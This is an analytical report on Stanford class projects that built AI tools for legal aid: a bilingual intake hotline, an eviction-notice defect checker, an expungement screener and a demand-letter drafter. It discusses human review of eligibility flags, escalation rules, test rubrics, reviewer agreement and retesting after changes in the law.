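The partner's housing line is open only part of the week, and many callers hang up before they reach an intake worker. The project's aim was a phone system that could handle the full intake in English and Spanish. It would check whether the caller was eligible, screen for conflicts of interest, ask more than 100 questions and enter the answers in the office's case management system during the call.

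*Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes eligibility criteria as nuanced and open-textured, meaning that somebody has to interpret words such as "household". Offices also have to revise the criteria often, as grants start and end.

A legal office has a conflict of interest when helping one person would mean acting against someone to whom it already owes a duty. If a woman phones about an eviction, and the husband who wants her out of the flat is already a client, the office may have to refuse her. By then the AI could have recorded everything she plans to tell the court. Hagan warns in *Why Legal Help AI R+D Gets Stuck* that intake tools often gather enough information to create this problem before the organisation notices. She recommends that the AI check the office's conflict records before it collects details, which on the phone means asking for names before asking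 what happened.

An early version of the hotline could tell callers at the end of the interview that they did not qualify. The team removed that feature. The system now records a tentative eligibility flag, and someone at the office reviews it before anyone turns the caller away.

The change protects callers from being wrongly refused and probably makes their answers more reliable. Hagan and Al Haider add in the revised version that, in user testing, callers who sensed that the system was about to reject them began giving false answers to qualify. It is unclear how common this would be among real callers, who have more to gain than testers. A caller who falsely claims that her employer has cut her hours may get past the AI, but the paralegal who phones her back then starts from a false record.

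The team's rule is stricter than that of the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which distributes federal money to American legal aid organisations. The LSC lets those organisations use automated systems to decide financial eligibility without a person if the decision requires no judgment. Sandman (2016), in *Program Letter 16-6*, gives the example of a woman who lives alone on a salary of four times the federal poverty guideline. The system may find her ineligible, and it gives her contact details in case she has questions. If her income were between 2 and 2.5 times the guideline, a person would check whether an obvious error had pushed it over the limit. In another example, the system sends a person any application that has "I don't know" for somebody's income. The letter does not address conflicts, immigration status or the type of legal problem.

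The team's rule seems the safer choice for a first pilot, because a voice system can mishear "fifteen thousand a year" as "fifty thousand", and the caller cannot see the mistake as she would on a web form. An immediate no may still be kinder to someone with an income four times the poverty guideline than the same answer two days later, because she could spend those two days looking for a lawyer elsewhere. The system could read out the names of other organisations for obviously ineligible callers to try while the office reviews the flag.

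Reviewing flags takes staff time, though much less than doing the interviews. If an office gets 60 calls a day and the AI flags 20 callers as probably ineligible, a paralegal who spends six minutes on each flag needs two hours to review them. Interviewing all 60 callers for 20 minutes each would take 20 hours. But if the paralegal spends only one minute on each flag and confirms nearly all of them, the AI is still rejecting callers in practice.

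To check a flag properly, she needs to see what the caller said about income as well as the total. The office could also ask her to write down a reason for each refusal. LegalServer's *Eligibility Screen* describes case management software that requires staff to give a reason when they override the software's finding on LSC eligibility, which may make it easier to agree with the finding.

Callers can also drop out without being refused. If each of 110 questions takes ten seconds to ask and answer, the call lasts over 18 minutes, and some people will run out of phone credit or have to go back to work. LSC's *9.1 Baseline for Intake and Telephonic Advice* lists technology for reviewing wait times and dropped calls. An office with an AI line should also record the question at which each caller hung up, separately for English and Spanish, to see whether Spanish speakers drop out more often.

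### Escalation rules for callers who cannot wait

Flagging a call for someone to read the next day doesn't help a caller who is in danger now. Hagan and Al Haider use the term "interaction safety" for handling a vulnerable person properly during the conversation. Their example is a system that recognises a caller in crisis and moves her to a special path instead of continuing with a hundred questions. In the table below, the second column comes from their report, and the other columns illustrate how an office might complete each rule.

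| Situation | Reported by Hagan and Al Haider | Trigger (illustration) | Who takes the call, and how fast (illustration) | What the caller hears first (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | The system should leave the script and use a special path | Any mention of self-harm or violence, or a sign that the caller cannot talk freely | Trained member of staff, by live transfer at once | "Are you safe to talk? If you are in danger now, call 911." |
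| Hostile caller | The system calms the caller and transfers them to a person, with a warning in the transcript | Threats, or abuse that continues after one attempt to calm the caller | Intake supervisor, by live transfer or a callback within two hours | "I'm passing you to a person, who will have your answers so far." |
| Uncertain eligibility | The system records a tentative flag and a person decides | Any answer that points to a refusal, any "I don't know", or answers that contradict each other | Intake paralegal, by the end of the next working day | "I can't decide whether we can help you. A person will check and call you tomorrow." |
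| Urgent deadline | No specific rule | Court papers, a sheriff's notice, changed locks, or any date to leave or respond within 14 days | Housing lawyer, the same day | "Keep those papers with you. A housing lawyer will call you today." |

The office has to decide which rule takes priority when two apply. The tenant in the eviction example must file her answer by 12 March. Suppose she phones on Friday 6 March and the AI flags her income as too high. If the office allows five working days for reviewing flags, a paralegal may not read hers until Friday 13 March, the day after the deadline. The delay would leave her no better off than a refusal. The deadline rule should therefore override the eligibility rule, and the AI should ask about court papers near the start of the call.

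Triggers that depend on particular words will miss some callers. An intake supervisor in Attorney at Law Magazine's *On The Front Line At Legal Aid* says that callers generally can't articulate their legal issue. In one sample call, a caller with a no-contact order against her abuser says that he lied to her landlord about living with her, and that the landlord wants her out by Saturday. She mentions no court papers, so a rule triggered only by mention of a summons would miss her call. A system that classifies the call as domestic abuse might send it to a family law team that doesn't act on the Saturday deadline. Her call should trigger both the crisis rule and the deadline rule, and whoever takes it needs to ask whether it's safe to call her back on that number.

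A live transfer also needs someone to answer it, and this partner has staff on the phones for only part of the week. An office that wants its AI line to take calls at other times, such as at night, needs a person on duty for crisis calls. Otherwise, the system can only give those callers emergency numbers, which falls well short of the rule in the table.

The team added the rule for hostile callers after noticing that its system calmed angry callers and transferred them correctly, but gave no warning to the staff member who took over. Under the rule, the system marks hostile or highly distressed language in the transcript it hands over, so that staff can prepare for the callback. This is a sensible protection for staff, but it could disadvantage the caller. A tenant may be swearing because her landlord has changed the locks and her children are outside. If staff leave marked calls until last,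 she will wait longest, so the office should make clear that the mark has no effect on priority.

### The faults that only partner staff found

The team tested the hotline in four rounds. The first used synthetic callers with invented circumstances. In the second, volunteers played the same characters live. In the third, the partner's own staff tried the system in their usual work setting, and in the fourth, testers tried to break it. Each round exposed new faults.

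Hagan and Al Haider call the third round decisive. The partner's paralegals found that the Spanish-language interview broke down, and that the system misrouted a matter and rejected a caller as ineligible too early. Tests with synthetic callers and volunteers had revealed none of these problems. The early rejection is the most worrying, since the team wanted above all to prevent wrong rejections.

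The likely reason is that synthetic callers share the assumptions of the people who invent them. Students who assume everyone knows their monthly income will invent callers who know it, and the system will handle those callers well. A paralegal on a housing line has spoken to people who are paid in cash, have a cousin who pays part of the rent, or switch to Spanish halfway through an answer.

Several of the worst bugs came from gaps in the team's knowledge of the existing hotline. The team had designed handovers before charting how the partner's staff did the job, so the system misrouted some matters and apparently had no way to record a callback for someone appealing a decision. The team concluded that a couple of conversations in week two could have prevented bugs that took extensive testing to find in week six, and that it should have had a real tester try the system by week three. Testing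 that early is compatible with taking the gates in order, because a paralegal who spends an hour with a rough prototype is looking for faults, and her session need not count as a usability result.

Synthetic callers may be more useful after staff testing than before it. The office can turn each fault staff find into a new test caller, such as a Spanish speaker whose income changes every week, and run the whole set again after each change to the system.

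### A score that ends in a permission

The office then has to turn test results into a decision. The hotline team wrote a rubric that scores each aspect of a call, and learned mostly from how the first version failed. It concluded that the worst failures should be covered by pass-or-fail conditions instead of the score, so that a tool that breaches one fails however well it does elsewhere. These failures include turning away an eligible caller and skipping a required disclosure, such as the statement that the caller is talking to an AI.

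The team also found that giving every aspect the same weight was a mistake. Suppose a system scores 60 out of 100 for eligibility, 70 for routing, 95 for voice quality and 95 for call length. The plain average is 80. If the office gives eligibility half the weight, routing 30% and the other two 10% each, the average falls to 70. With a pass mark of 75, the tool would pass under equal weights but fail under the office's, so staff should agree on the weights before anyone sees the scores.

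A manager needs to know what she may now do with the tool, so a pass alone is not much help to her. The team wanted the score to determine what the tool may be used for and how much supervision it needs. Hagan and Al Haider give no thresholds, so those in the next table are illustrative. The table includes a shadow run, a period in which the AI works on real matters and staff compare its output with their own work but never use it.

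| Result | Permitted scope | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of any pass-or-fail condition | No real callers | Staff repeat the tests after the repair |
| No breach, score below 75 | Shadow run on housing calls | Staff do every intake themselves |
| No breach, score from 75 to 89 | Overflow housing calls in office hours | A paralegal reads every transcript the same day |
| No breach, score of 90 or more | All housing calls in office hours | A paralegal reviews every flag and a sample of the other transcripts |

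The office should calculate the results separately for each language. If four-fifths of the test calls are in English, the overall average will still look respectable even if the Spanish interview fails completely. In that case, it would be sensible to permit the AI to take only English calls.

A system could meet the pass-or-fail condition of never turning away an eligible caller by sending every caller to a person, but this would save the office almost no work. The scored part of the rubric therefore needs to include how often the AI reaches the right result without help.

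### Who shaped the tool and who could approve it

Co-design means designing a tool and its safeguards together with the staff who will use and supervise it and, where possible, with clients. On the hotline, the partner's most valuable contribution may have been to reject three proposals. It would not let the system email callers a summary of their interview, because of privacy risks such as a tenant sharing an email account with the person she is trying to leave. It also rejected a plan to have the system fetch income limits from the web. Authorised staff now put the yearly poverty guidelines in a folder by hand, because a live search might return a wrong number and make every eligibility result that depends on it unreliable. The partner also turned down a web chat because it knew its callers would not use one. Hagan and Al Haider report that later testing bore out all three decisions.

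The partner had less influence on the rubric. The students wrote it and then asked the paralegals to validate it, an order the team later regretted. People who receive a finished marking scheme tend to correct its details and accept its structure. The paralegals will supervise the tool, so their view of what makes an intake good or dangerous should decide from the start what the rubric measures.

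That takes work, because the experts in the five projects had no checklist to hand over. They relied on judgment built up over years, and the students had to spend hours going through examples with them to turn it into criteria others could apply. Hagan and Al Haider suggest asking the partner early on which case or past tool failure would make it unwilling to go ahead at all. A hotline might describe a family who lost their home after the office wrongly told them they earned too much to qualify, and the rubric could include that error as a pass-or-fail condition.

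Frontline staff usually can't approve a pilot. One of the five teams assumed for two quarters that its main contact could, and learned only near the end that the decision was up to someone else in the organisation who had taken no part in the work. A team that learns this late may have to reopen questions it thought it had settled, such as who pays for hosting or how much risk the office will accept. Teams should ask at the first meeting who can approve the pilot and what that person would need to see.

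The shortage of expert time limits how fast a pilot can go. Hagan and Al Haider give the example of an expert who can review one batch of test cases a week and a supervising attorney who can review one a month. Over three months, the attorney reviews three batches. If she finds a serious fault in the first, she can check the repair in the second, which leaves one review for everything else. Faster software development doesn't give her more time to review, so a funder who wants a quicker pilot would do better to pay for more of her hours.

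The hotline will also need engineers' time. The students came to see their prototype, much of it AI-generated code, as a working description of what the system should do. They wanted it to pass a separate professional review of its security and error handling before any real client used it.

### The earlier prototype in San Bernardino

Between autumn 2024 and March 2025, an earlier class had built an intake tool with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, a nonprofit law firm in California. It was a text chat in a web browser, the format that the hotline's partner later rejected. Fixed rules handled clear-cut criteria such as citizenship and income, while a language model asked follow-up questions about the client's story. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) reports that there were 114 screening questions and that the firm had more than 30 eligibility rules.

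The San Bernardino attorneys insisted from early on that only a person could decide that someone was ineligible. The students designed the chat to favour inclusion and send doubtful cases to staff. In one test, a client's income was slightly above the limit but a disability might have qualified her under an exception, and the AI noted the income and tagged the case for review. It told some ineligible clients that they "might not" qualify. That is milder than a refusal, but an eligible person who heard it might give up before anyone phoned her. The hotline doesn't tell callers the result, which is probably safer. The Lab recommends that people review at least a sample of "rejected" intakes, whereas the hotline's rule is that a person reviews every one.

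The students tested the prototype on 16 scenarios for which a law student or attorney had set the expected result. It matched the expected result on eligibility about 90% of the time, against a target of 80%, and never turned away an eligible client. The lack of wrongful refusals is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if all 16 clients had been eligible, a tool that wrongly refuses one in ten would have nearly a one-in-five chance of refusing none of them. The AI also missed some secondary problems. When a client had both an eviction and mould in the flat, its summary left out the possible claim about the mould, which the attorneys thought a human intake worker would have flagged.

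The Lab reports that the AI interview took five to ten minutes, compared with about 15 for a typical phone intake. Answering all 114 questions in ten minutes would leave about five seconds for each, so the simulated clients probably answered fewer, and real clients would likely take longer.

For emergencies, the Lab's target was for the AI to bring in a person every time a red flag appeared, such as a mention of self-harm. In the one such case tested, a client with nowhere to go wrote that she was thinking of doing "something drastic". The AI replied with sympathy and said it would notify the team, which the Lab counted as meeting the target. One success is little evidence of how often the AI would miss a crisis, and a promise to notify the team protects the client only if a message reaches someone who is there to read it.

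The planned response to court deadlines was weaker. At the end of the chat, the AI told clients to expect a call or email within one business day, and that anyone with an urgent court date could also phone the hotline. But callers to that hotline could wait an hour or more at busy times, which was one reason for building the chat. The AI already flagged urgent cases in its summary for staff, so the office could have had a lawyer phone those clients.

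The Lab also drafted a notice for the start of the chat that told clients they were dealing with a virtual assistant, not a lawyer, and asked for their consent. It wanted clients to be able to reach a person throughout the chat. Both measures would also apply to a phone line, where the system would have to speak the notice in the caller's language before the first question.

For a first pilot, the Lab suggested either using the chat after hours and for overflow calls, or having intake staff run it alongside their own interviews. It considered the first option relatively low-risk because those clients would otherwise leave a voicemail or reach nobody. The risk is low for routine enquiries, but someone in danger at midnight may spend ten minutes answering questions, believing that help is coming. The second option, which is close to a shadow run, would save no time at first, but staff would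 be present for every emergency and the office could see how many the AI had missed.

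## Eviction notices and criminal records: findings a lawyer can check quickly

A tenant who comes to a legal aid office or a courthouse eviction clinic often brings the notice her landlord gave her before suing. In California, this may be a three-day notice to pay the overdue rent or move out. A mistake in the notice can give her a defence, so someone has to read it closely, and at a busy clinic that may be a volunteer who rarely handles evictions. Another team in the Stanford class built a tool for that volunteer. The volunteer uploads the notice, the tool lists possible legal defects, and a supervising lawyer checks the findings.

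A defect in an eviction notice can be easy to miss. In *Eshagian v. Cepeda*, decided in June 2025, a California appeal court held a notice invalid even though it was titled "3 Day Notice To Pay Or Quit". The notice didn't explicitly warn that the landlord would take back the home if the tenant didn't pay, according to Legal Professionals, Inc.'s *Unlawful Detainer Updated Requirements for Notices to Pay Rent or Quit*. It also lacked information that an ordinary tenant needs to work out the deadline, according to California Apartment Association's *New court decision impacts three-day notices*. The law firm Weintraub's *CRE Alert* (2025) warns landlords that they cannot evict a tenant on a notice that doesn't strictly comply with the legal requirements, though a landlord can usually serve a corrected notice and start again.

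Few tenants have anyone to look for such defects. In Los Angeles County eviction cases in 2023, nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants, and more than half of tenants never filed an answer, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026).

### From word searches to written rules

The team's first version searched each notice for patterns of words. This kept client data local and forced the students to write an exact definition of each defect, but accuracy stalled at around 20%. Hagan and Al Haider do not explain how the team measured accuracy. Tossing a coin to decide whether each notice was defective would give the right answer about half the time, so the figure probably reflects a stricter test, such as the share of notices on which the tool got every defect right.

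The notice in *Eshagian* suggests why word searches do badly. A program that searches for "3 day", "pay" and "quit" finds all three in the title and passes the notice. To find the fault, it would have to determine whether an ordinary tenant who read the whole page would know what she had to do, by when, and what would happen if she didn't. Adding search patterns helps only with wordings someone has anticipated.

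The team then tried a language model, writing a separate rule for each defect rather than just asking the model whether a notice was valid. Each rule has the five parts shown below. The right-hand column illustrates how a lawyer might fill them in after *Eshagian*.

| Part of the rule | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Kind of check | Required information is missing |
| Statute | California Code of Civil Procedure, section 1161(2) |
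| Flag the notice if | Nothing in it tells the tenant when the three days begin or how to count them |
| Do not flag it if | It gives the last date for payment, or explains how to count the days from a date the tenant knows |
| Text to quote | Every sentence about when the tenant must pay |

With a rule like this, the lawyer can see whether a wrong verdict came from the model misreading the notice or from an error in the rule. Hagan and Al Haider call the results promising but give no accuracy figure for this version, so it is unclear how far the accuracy improved on 20%.

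Switching to a language model may also lose the privacy of the earlier version, if the office has to send the notice to an outside company. When the team audited the tool halfway through the quarter, it found tenants' names, addresses, contact details and incomes in the database. The team had collected demographic details only because intake forms usually do, and it then removed those fields. An office that is told a tool stores nothing should therefore have someone inspect the running system, since the design document may describe only what the builders intended.

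The students also sorted the tool's risks into those it reduces, those it carries over from the manual process, and those it creates. A volunteer's ignorance of the statute would belong in the first group, a missing second page in the second, and an invented quotation in the third. This exercise is useful for an office planning a pilot because its existing review process is unlikely to check for new risks.

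The team realised late that reading the notice was only a small part of the job. The volunteer needs to complete form UD-105, California's answer to an eviction lawsuit, and learns of most of the defences on it by talking to the tenant. For instance, a landlord's failure to repair the heating does not appear on the notice. The students had started with the document because that was their class assignment, but came to see the tool as an interview with a document check attached. A volunteer who sees "no defects found" on the screen must not conclude that the tenant has no defence.

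### Why the tool shows its reasons for clearing a notice

The tool gives the statute, a written reason and an exact quotation from the notice with every verdict, even when it finds no defect. In the original version of the class report, the team considered this record more valuable than the detector.

Quoting the relevant sentence of the notice with each rule should shorten the review because the lawyer no longer has to find the sentence and look up the statute. If the tool applies 12 rules to each notice and comparing a quotation with its rule takes 20 seconds, the lawyer can check all 12 verdicts in four minutes. Hagan and Al Haider likewise expect a supervising attorney to need only a few minutes per case, though they report no timings.

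The tool's reasons for clearing a notice matter because a lawyer who sees only the flagged notices can remove false alarms but cannot find missed defects. Suppose that 40 of 100 notices are defective, and the tool flags 30 of them along with eight sound ones. A lawyer who reads the 38 flagged notices can correct the eight false alarms, but she never sees the other ten defective notices. If she also reads the tool's reasons for clearing notices, she may see "Deadline: no defect" beside the quotation "pay within three days" and can tell at once that the quotation does not specify when the three days begin.

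Quotations are less helpful for rules that forbid something, such as adding late fees to the rent demanded. The tool can quote the line with the fee when it flags a notice, but it has no line to quote when it clears one, so the lawyer has to check the notice herself to confirm that it includes no late fees. The screen should therefore show the whole notice beside the findings.

The model may also invent or alter a quotation. Ordinary software can guard against this by searching the notice for the quoted words and rejecting the verdict if they aren't there. This confirms that the words appear in the notice, but not that they support the verdict. And if software misread a blurred date in a photograph of the notice, the quotation will match the misread text and pass the check, which is another reason to show the lawyer the original image.

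### Is a 70% tool with sign-off safer than a 95% tool without it?

The team argued that safety depends on the tool and its reviewers together. Hagan and Al Haider originally wrote that a 70% accurate tool with mandatory attorney sign-off "is safer than" a 95% accurate one without that oversight. In the revised version, they wrote only that the first tool "might ultimately be safer".

Whether it is safer depends on the catch rate. Over 100 notices, with at most one error in each, the 95% tool makes five errors and all of them escape. The 70% tool makes 30. If all errors do equal harm, reviewed output is safer only when

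30% × (1 − catch rate) < 5%

The lawyer must therefore catch more than 83% of the errors. If she corrects 25 of the 30, five remain, which is no better than the unreviewed tool, so she has to correct at least 26. An 80% catch rate would leave six errors. Hagan and Al Haider report no measured catch rate, so the claim remains a hypothesis about the reviewers.

If half of the 30 errors are missed defects, a lawyer who reads only the flags can correct at most 15 errors, a catch rate of 50%. Her sign-off then cannot make the 70% tool safer, however good she is. She also has to check the cleared verdicts, which the team's record allows her to do.

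The lawyer also needs enough time to check each notice. At five minutes each, a clinic that sees 40 tenants in a morning needs three hours and 20 minutes of her time. With only one hour, she has 90 seconds per notice and may start to sign without opening the quotations.

The calculation holds only if the reviewer never changes a correct verdict to a wrong one. If she does this twice in 100 notices, she must miss fewer than three of the tool's errors, and the catch rate she needs rises above 90%. A volunteer with an hour's training might well make two such changes.

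Errors also differ in seriousness. A false alarm may lead the lawyer to raise a weak defence, which wastes time and perhaps some credibility, while a missed defect may lose the tenant the argument that would have won. Suppose the 70% tool makes 15 errors of each kind, and the lawyer corrects 14 false alarms and 11 missed defects. Five errors remain uncorrected, the same number as with the 95% tool, but four of them are missed defects. If only one of the 95% tool's uncorrected errors is a missed defect, tenants are better off with the 95% tool.

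The team's basic point still seems right, but the comparison is a little artificial. American lawyers have to supervise this kind of work anyway, so the practical choice is between two reviewed tools. Accuracy still matters when a lawyer signs off on the work. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, then for every 100 findings they miss six errors from the tool that is 70% accurate and one from the tool that is 95% accurate. Even if they relax with the better tool and catch only half of its errors, they miss an average of two or three.

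The original report also compared the tools on speed. The team preferred a 70% tool that takes five minutes, plus five minutes of attorney review, to a 90% tool that takes 20 minutes, because "a fast human catches the errors". The first option leaves fewer errors only if the lawyer catches more than two-thirds of them. The comparison also omits a third option, adding the same five-minute review to the 90% tool. That takes 25 minutes, but if the lawyer catches 80% of errors, it lets through two per 100 notices instead of six. This may be too slow for a tenant about to go into the courtroom, but the extra 15 minutes seem well spent if the tenant's answer is due next week. The revised report drops these figures and describes the tool as a quick preliminary pass before a thorough human review.

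### When two experienced reviewers disagree

All these calculations assume that somebody knows which verdicts are wrong. Two experienced reviewers labeled the same synthetic notices for the team, and they disagreed with each other about as much as either disagreed with the model. Hagan and Al Haider write that agreement was too low to use either reviewer's labels as the answer key, but they do not give the statistics.

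The usual statistic for two reviewers is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In a hypothetical test, two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each label 200 notices:

| | Ben flags | Ben clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
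| Ana flags | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Ana clears | 25 | 95 | 120 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Ana and Ben agree on 150 notices, or 75%. Each flags 40% of the notices. If they labelled at random at that rate, both would flag a notice 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both would clear it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree by chance 52% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.48, which means they achieved a little under half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

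Kappa is particularly useful when defects are rare, because two reviewers who each flag few notices will agree on most of them by chance. If each reviewer flags 20 of 200 notices and only ten of those are the same, they agree on 90% of the notices. But they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44.

Disagreement on this scale makes the tool's accuracy very uncertain. Suppose the model gives the same label as Ana and Ben on 125 of the 150 notices where they agree, and agrees with each of them on half of the 50 disputed notices. It then matches each of them 75% of the time, as often as they match each other. If Ana and Ben are right whenever they agree, the model is certainly right on 125 notices and wrong on 25. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5% to 87.5%, depending on who is right about the other 50. To let through fewer than five errors per 100 notices, the lawyer would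 have to catch more than 60% of the model's errors if its accuracy is 87.5%, and nearly 87% of them if it is 62.5%.

Experts therefore have to settle the disputed notices before anyone scores the tool. Otherwise the developers may spend weeks adjusting the model to copy Ana's mistakes, and a lawyer who corrects a real error may be marked wrong because Ben made the same error. Hagan and Al Haider conclude that once reviewers disagree this much, better instructions to the model will not improve accuracy further.

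The office could ask a senior housing lawyer to decide each disputed notice and write down why. Some disputes will be simple mistakes by a reviewer. Others will arise because the labelling rule is ambiguous, and she should then rewrite it and have both reviewers label a new set of notices. The remaining disputes may concern law that the courts have not settled. Before *Eshagian*, two competent lawyers could reasonably have disagreed about whether a notice had to explain how to count the three days. For such notices, the best reference answer may be "uncertain, refer to a senior lawyer", and the tool should lose marks for a confident answer either way.

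The team built its prototype before it had assembled its first test set or measured agreement between people, so its early confidence was based on intuition. It regretted this order and now recommends writing the legal tests, building the test set and measuring agreement before building the tool.

### Fixed rules for criminal records

The expungement team used AI less. Expungement means clearing or sealing a criminal record, which can make it easier to find work and housing. About one in four Oklahomans has a record, and many could clear some of their charges, but working out which charges qualify and when is complicated. The team built a screener to help junior attorneys do this and teach them the rules as they work.

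Pennsylvania's Expungement Generator, developed in 2011, cut the time to produce an expungement petition from several hours to several minutes, and lawyers have used it for over 30,000 petitions, according to Community Legal Services of Philadelphia's *Automated Record Clearing Tools for Your Legal Aid Practice* (2023). The Oklahoma screener determines whether a charge qualifies, which takes more legal judgment than filling in a petition. It mainly uses a decision tree, a fixed series of questions based on Oklahoma statutes, and uses AI for only one narrow classification step.

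The team divided the work by how much judgment each part requires. The tool uses fixed rules to quickly look up statutes, classify charges and calculate waiting periods. It slows the attorney down when charge descriptions are ambiguous, categories are borderline or records involve several counties.

Suppose a rule lets someone apply five years after completing her sentence if she has had no new conviction. (This is a simplified example, not Oklahoma law.) A woman completed her sentence in Tulsa on 3 May 2021, so the software calculates that she can apply from 3 May 2026. But her record also has a 2023 entry from another county, with an abbreviated charge and no clear outcome. If the court dismissed that case, she is eligible, but if it convicted her, she has to wait. The date calculation is routine, but the unclear entry should go to a senior lawyer, who can obtain the court file.

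The team built in this escalation for uncertain charges. It also found that its early warnings were too soft, and replaced them with "hard stops" that the user must read and acknowledge before continuing. These will probably work better if they are rare, because an attorney who sees one on nearly every record may soon click through without reading. The screener could instead prompt her to enter the outcome of the 2023 case, which she can't do without looking it up.

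An attorney who disagrees with a result can override it and record her reason. If nine of twelve overrides in a month concern the same drug charge, the supervisor knows which rule to examine. But the override log contains only errors that somebody noticed, so a specialist should also check a sample of results that nobody overrode.

The partner objected to an early version that gave verdicts without the statutory reasoning. The objection was sound because a junior attorney cannot check a bare "not eligible" without repeating the whole analysis. Specialists used the screener easily, but even with the statute in front of them, some lawyers from other fields got stuck immediately because they did not know how to read a criminal-history report. Limiting such a tool to lawyers does not solve this. Native Hawaiian Legal Corporation's *Pilipuka Agent*, an AI expungement tool in development in Hawai'i,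 is for licensed legal professionals, but the Stanford results suggest that a licence is weak evidence that someone can check a criminal record. Offices that expect occasional volunteers to use a screener should include some of them in its tests.

### Testing again after every change

Both tools depend on laws that change. After *Eshagian*, the California Apartment Association recommended that landlords stop using its notice forms while it revised them. A checker that still applied the old rules would have passed notices written on those forms. In spring 2026, the Judicial Council of California's *Unlawful Detainer* (2026) proposed changes to the UD-105 answer form to reflect three new laws, so a tool that fills in the form may also need an update.

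Both teams wanted legal staff to make such changes without a programmer. The eviction team was working towards a design that describes each defect in a short paragraph of plain English, which a lawyer or paralegal can rewrite. The expungement team designed a dashboard where staff can edit waiting periods, thresholds and lists of disqualifying offences. It shows the date of each rule's last update, and a log records who changed the rule, what they changed and on what authority.

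The screener reruns its set of synthetic cases whenever someone saves a change, because a small edit can have unintended effects. If a paralegal enters a waiting period of 30 years instead of three, a test client who finished her sentence 12 years ago will become ineligible, and the paralegal can correct the mistake before the rule goes live. The eviction team's design also requires scoring the tool again on labelled notices before staff use a new version.

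This protection depends on the test cases. If every synthetic client finished her sentence more than ten years ago, the tests will pass even if someone typed four years instead of three. The set needs clients just inside and just outside each limit, such as two years and 11 months and three years and one month for a three-year limit. The expected answers must also change with the law. If the waiting period falls from five years to three, a client at four years becomes eligible, and a test with the old answer will report the correct new result as an error. A second lawyer should approve the revised answer, because someone who misunderstands the new statute will probably make the same mistake in both the rule and the test.

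Offices should also rerun the tests when they change the language model, even if no legal rule has changed, because a new model may produce a different result from the same paragraph.

### Errors that surface months later

Re-testing protects future clients, but some earlier clients may already have received wrong results. The expungement team pointed out that clients never use the screener, so they cannot report its faults. An error may affect them only months later, when a court rejects the petition and it is too late to fix the mistake. By then it is nearly impossible to trace the rejection to a particular screener result.

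Suppose a junior attorney screens a client in March and the tool wrongly finds her eligible. The office files a petition in June, and the court rejects it in September. A three-month pilot that began in March would have ended before anyone complained about this error, and its managers might already have decided to extend the tool to other offices. They would need specialists to check a sample of results during the pilot, because petition outcomes would arrive too late for their decision.

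Like a wrong refusal at intake, a wrong finding of "not eligible" is even harder to discover, because there is no petition for a court to reject. The client may spend years explaining to employers a conviction she could have cleared. The specialists' sample should therefore include many clients whom the office turned away or told to wait.

To trace errors later, the office can store each result with the version of the rules that produced it, the criminal record the attorney used and any override. If it discovers in September that a rule was wrong from February to May, it can rescreen everyone from those months and contact the people whose results change. To do this, it also needs permission to keep the records and current contact details for people who may have moved several times since.

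Hagan and Al Haider said they would publish the teams' reports separately. The revised version refers readers to Legal Help Commons, a shared library that is meant to include each project's test suite and results. Those results should help show whether the notice checker has improved enough to be useful and how often reviewers disagreed.

The Lab also plans longer trials. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Justice AI Co-Pilots* describes four tools that the Lab intends to build and pilot over two years with Gates Foundation money. Two are for eviction defence and two are for reentry debt (the fines, fees and restitution that people may owe after prison). Stanford Law School's *Empowering Legal Aid* names the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles as the partner on eviction and Legal Aid Services of Oklahoma as the partner on debt. The subjects and places overlap with the class projects, but neither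 announcement mentions expungement, so the Oklahoma pilot may not include the screener. If it does, two years could be long enough to follow many petitions to a court's decision, provided that the office records from the first day which results led to a petition and which clients it told that they did not qualify.

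## Demand letters and court declarations: clients who cannot check the draft

The tools for eviction notices and criminal records give their findings to lawyers or volunteers. Two other teams in the Stanford course began with tools that would interview a tenant and write a document in her name. The tenant knows her story better than any reviewer, but she probably can't tell whether the document makes the right legal request or leaves out something she needs.

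One of the two tools drafts letters asking a landlord for a reasonable accommodation, a change to rules or services that a tenant needs because of a disability. A common example is an exception to a "no pets" rule. A chatbot asks the tenant about her disability and the change she wants, then drafts the letter for a lawyer to review. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) describes a prototype that an earlier class built with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino.

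### How a fluent letter can lose the main request

The 2026 team found that a long interview could exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. A tenant might begin by asking to keep her support dog, then spend half an hour on her parking space, the stairs and her landlord's past behaviour. When the model writes the letter, the start of the interview may no longer fit in the window. The letter then makes a polite, well-argued request for the parking space and omits the dog. If it goes out, the landlord has no duty to respond about the dog. Hagan and Al Haider consider this failure especially dangerous because nothing in the letter looks wrong.

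A model with a larger context window would have this fault less often, but it could still leave out a request that fits in the window.

The team solved this by saving the key facts separately as the tenant gives them, then writing the letter from that record instead of the transcript. For this tenant, the record might contain two entries, "keep support dog" and "parking space by the entrance", each with her reason. The record is short, so the model can process all of it at once. Ordinary software can also count the requests in the record and block a letter that contains fewer.

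This works only if the record includes the dog. If the builders provide only one field for "accommodation requested", the request for a parking space may overwrite the request to keep the dog, and the letter will match a record that is wrong. The chatbot could read the entries back to the tenant before drafting: "You want to keep your dog and to have the parking space by the entrance. Is anything missing?" She can answer that question reliably even if she cannot judge the finished letter.

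The 2025 class might not have noticed that the letter left out the dog. It wanted each letter to be free of invented facts, legally accurate, properly structured and complete, but it counted a letter as complete if it had the usual parts, such as the request, its connection to the disability and the legal right to it. A letter about the parking space alone has all of those parts. Lawyers in San Bernardino felt that the prototype's letters were about 80–90% ready to send, but such a letter could still leave out the request the tenant called about. The Lab does not report how many letters the lawyers read or what scores they gave.

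### What a reviewer of the letter cannot see

In both versions, a lawyer has to approve the letter before anyone sends it. The 2026 team concluded that this review was not enough, because the chatbot could mislead or harm a tenant during the interview in ways the letter would not show.

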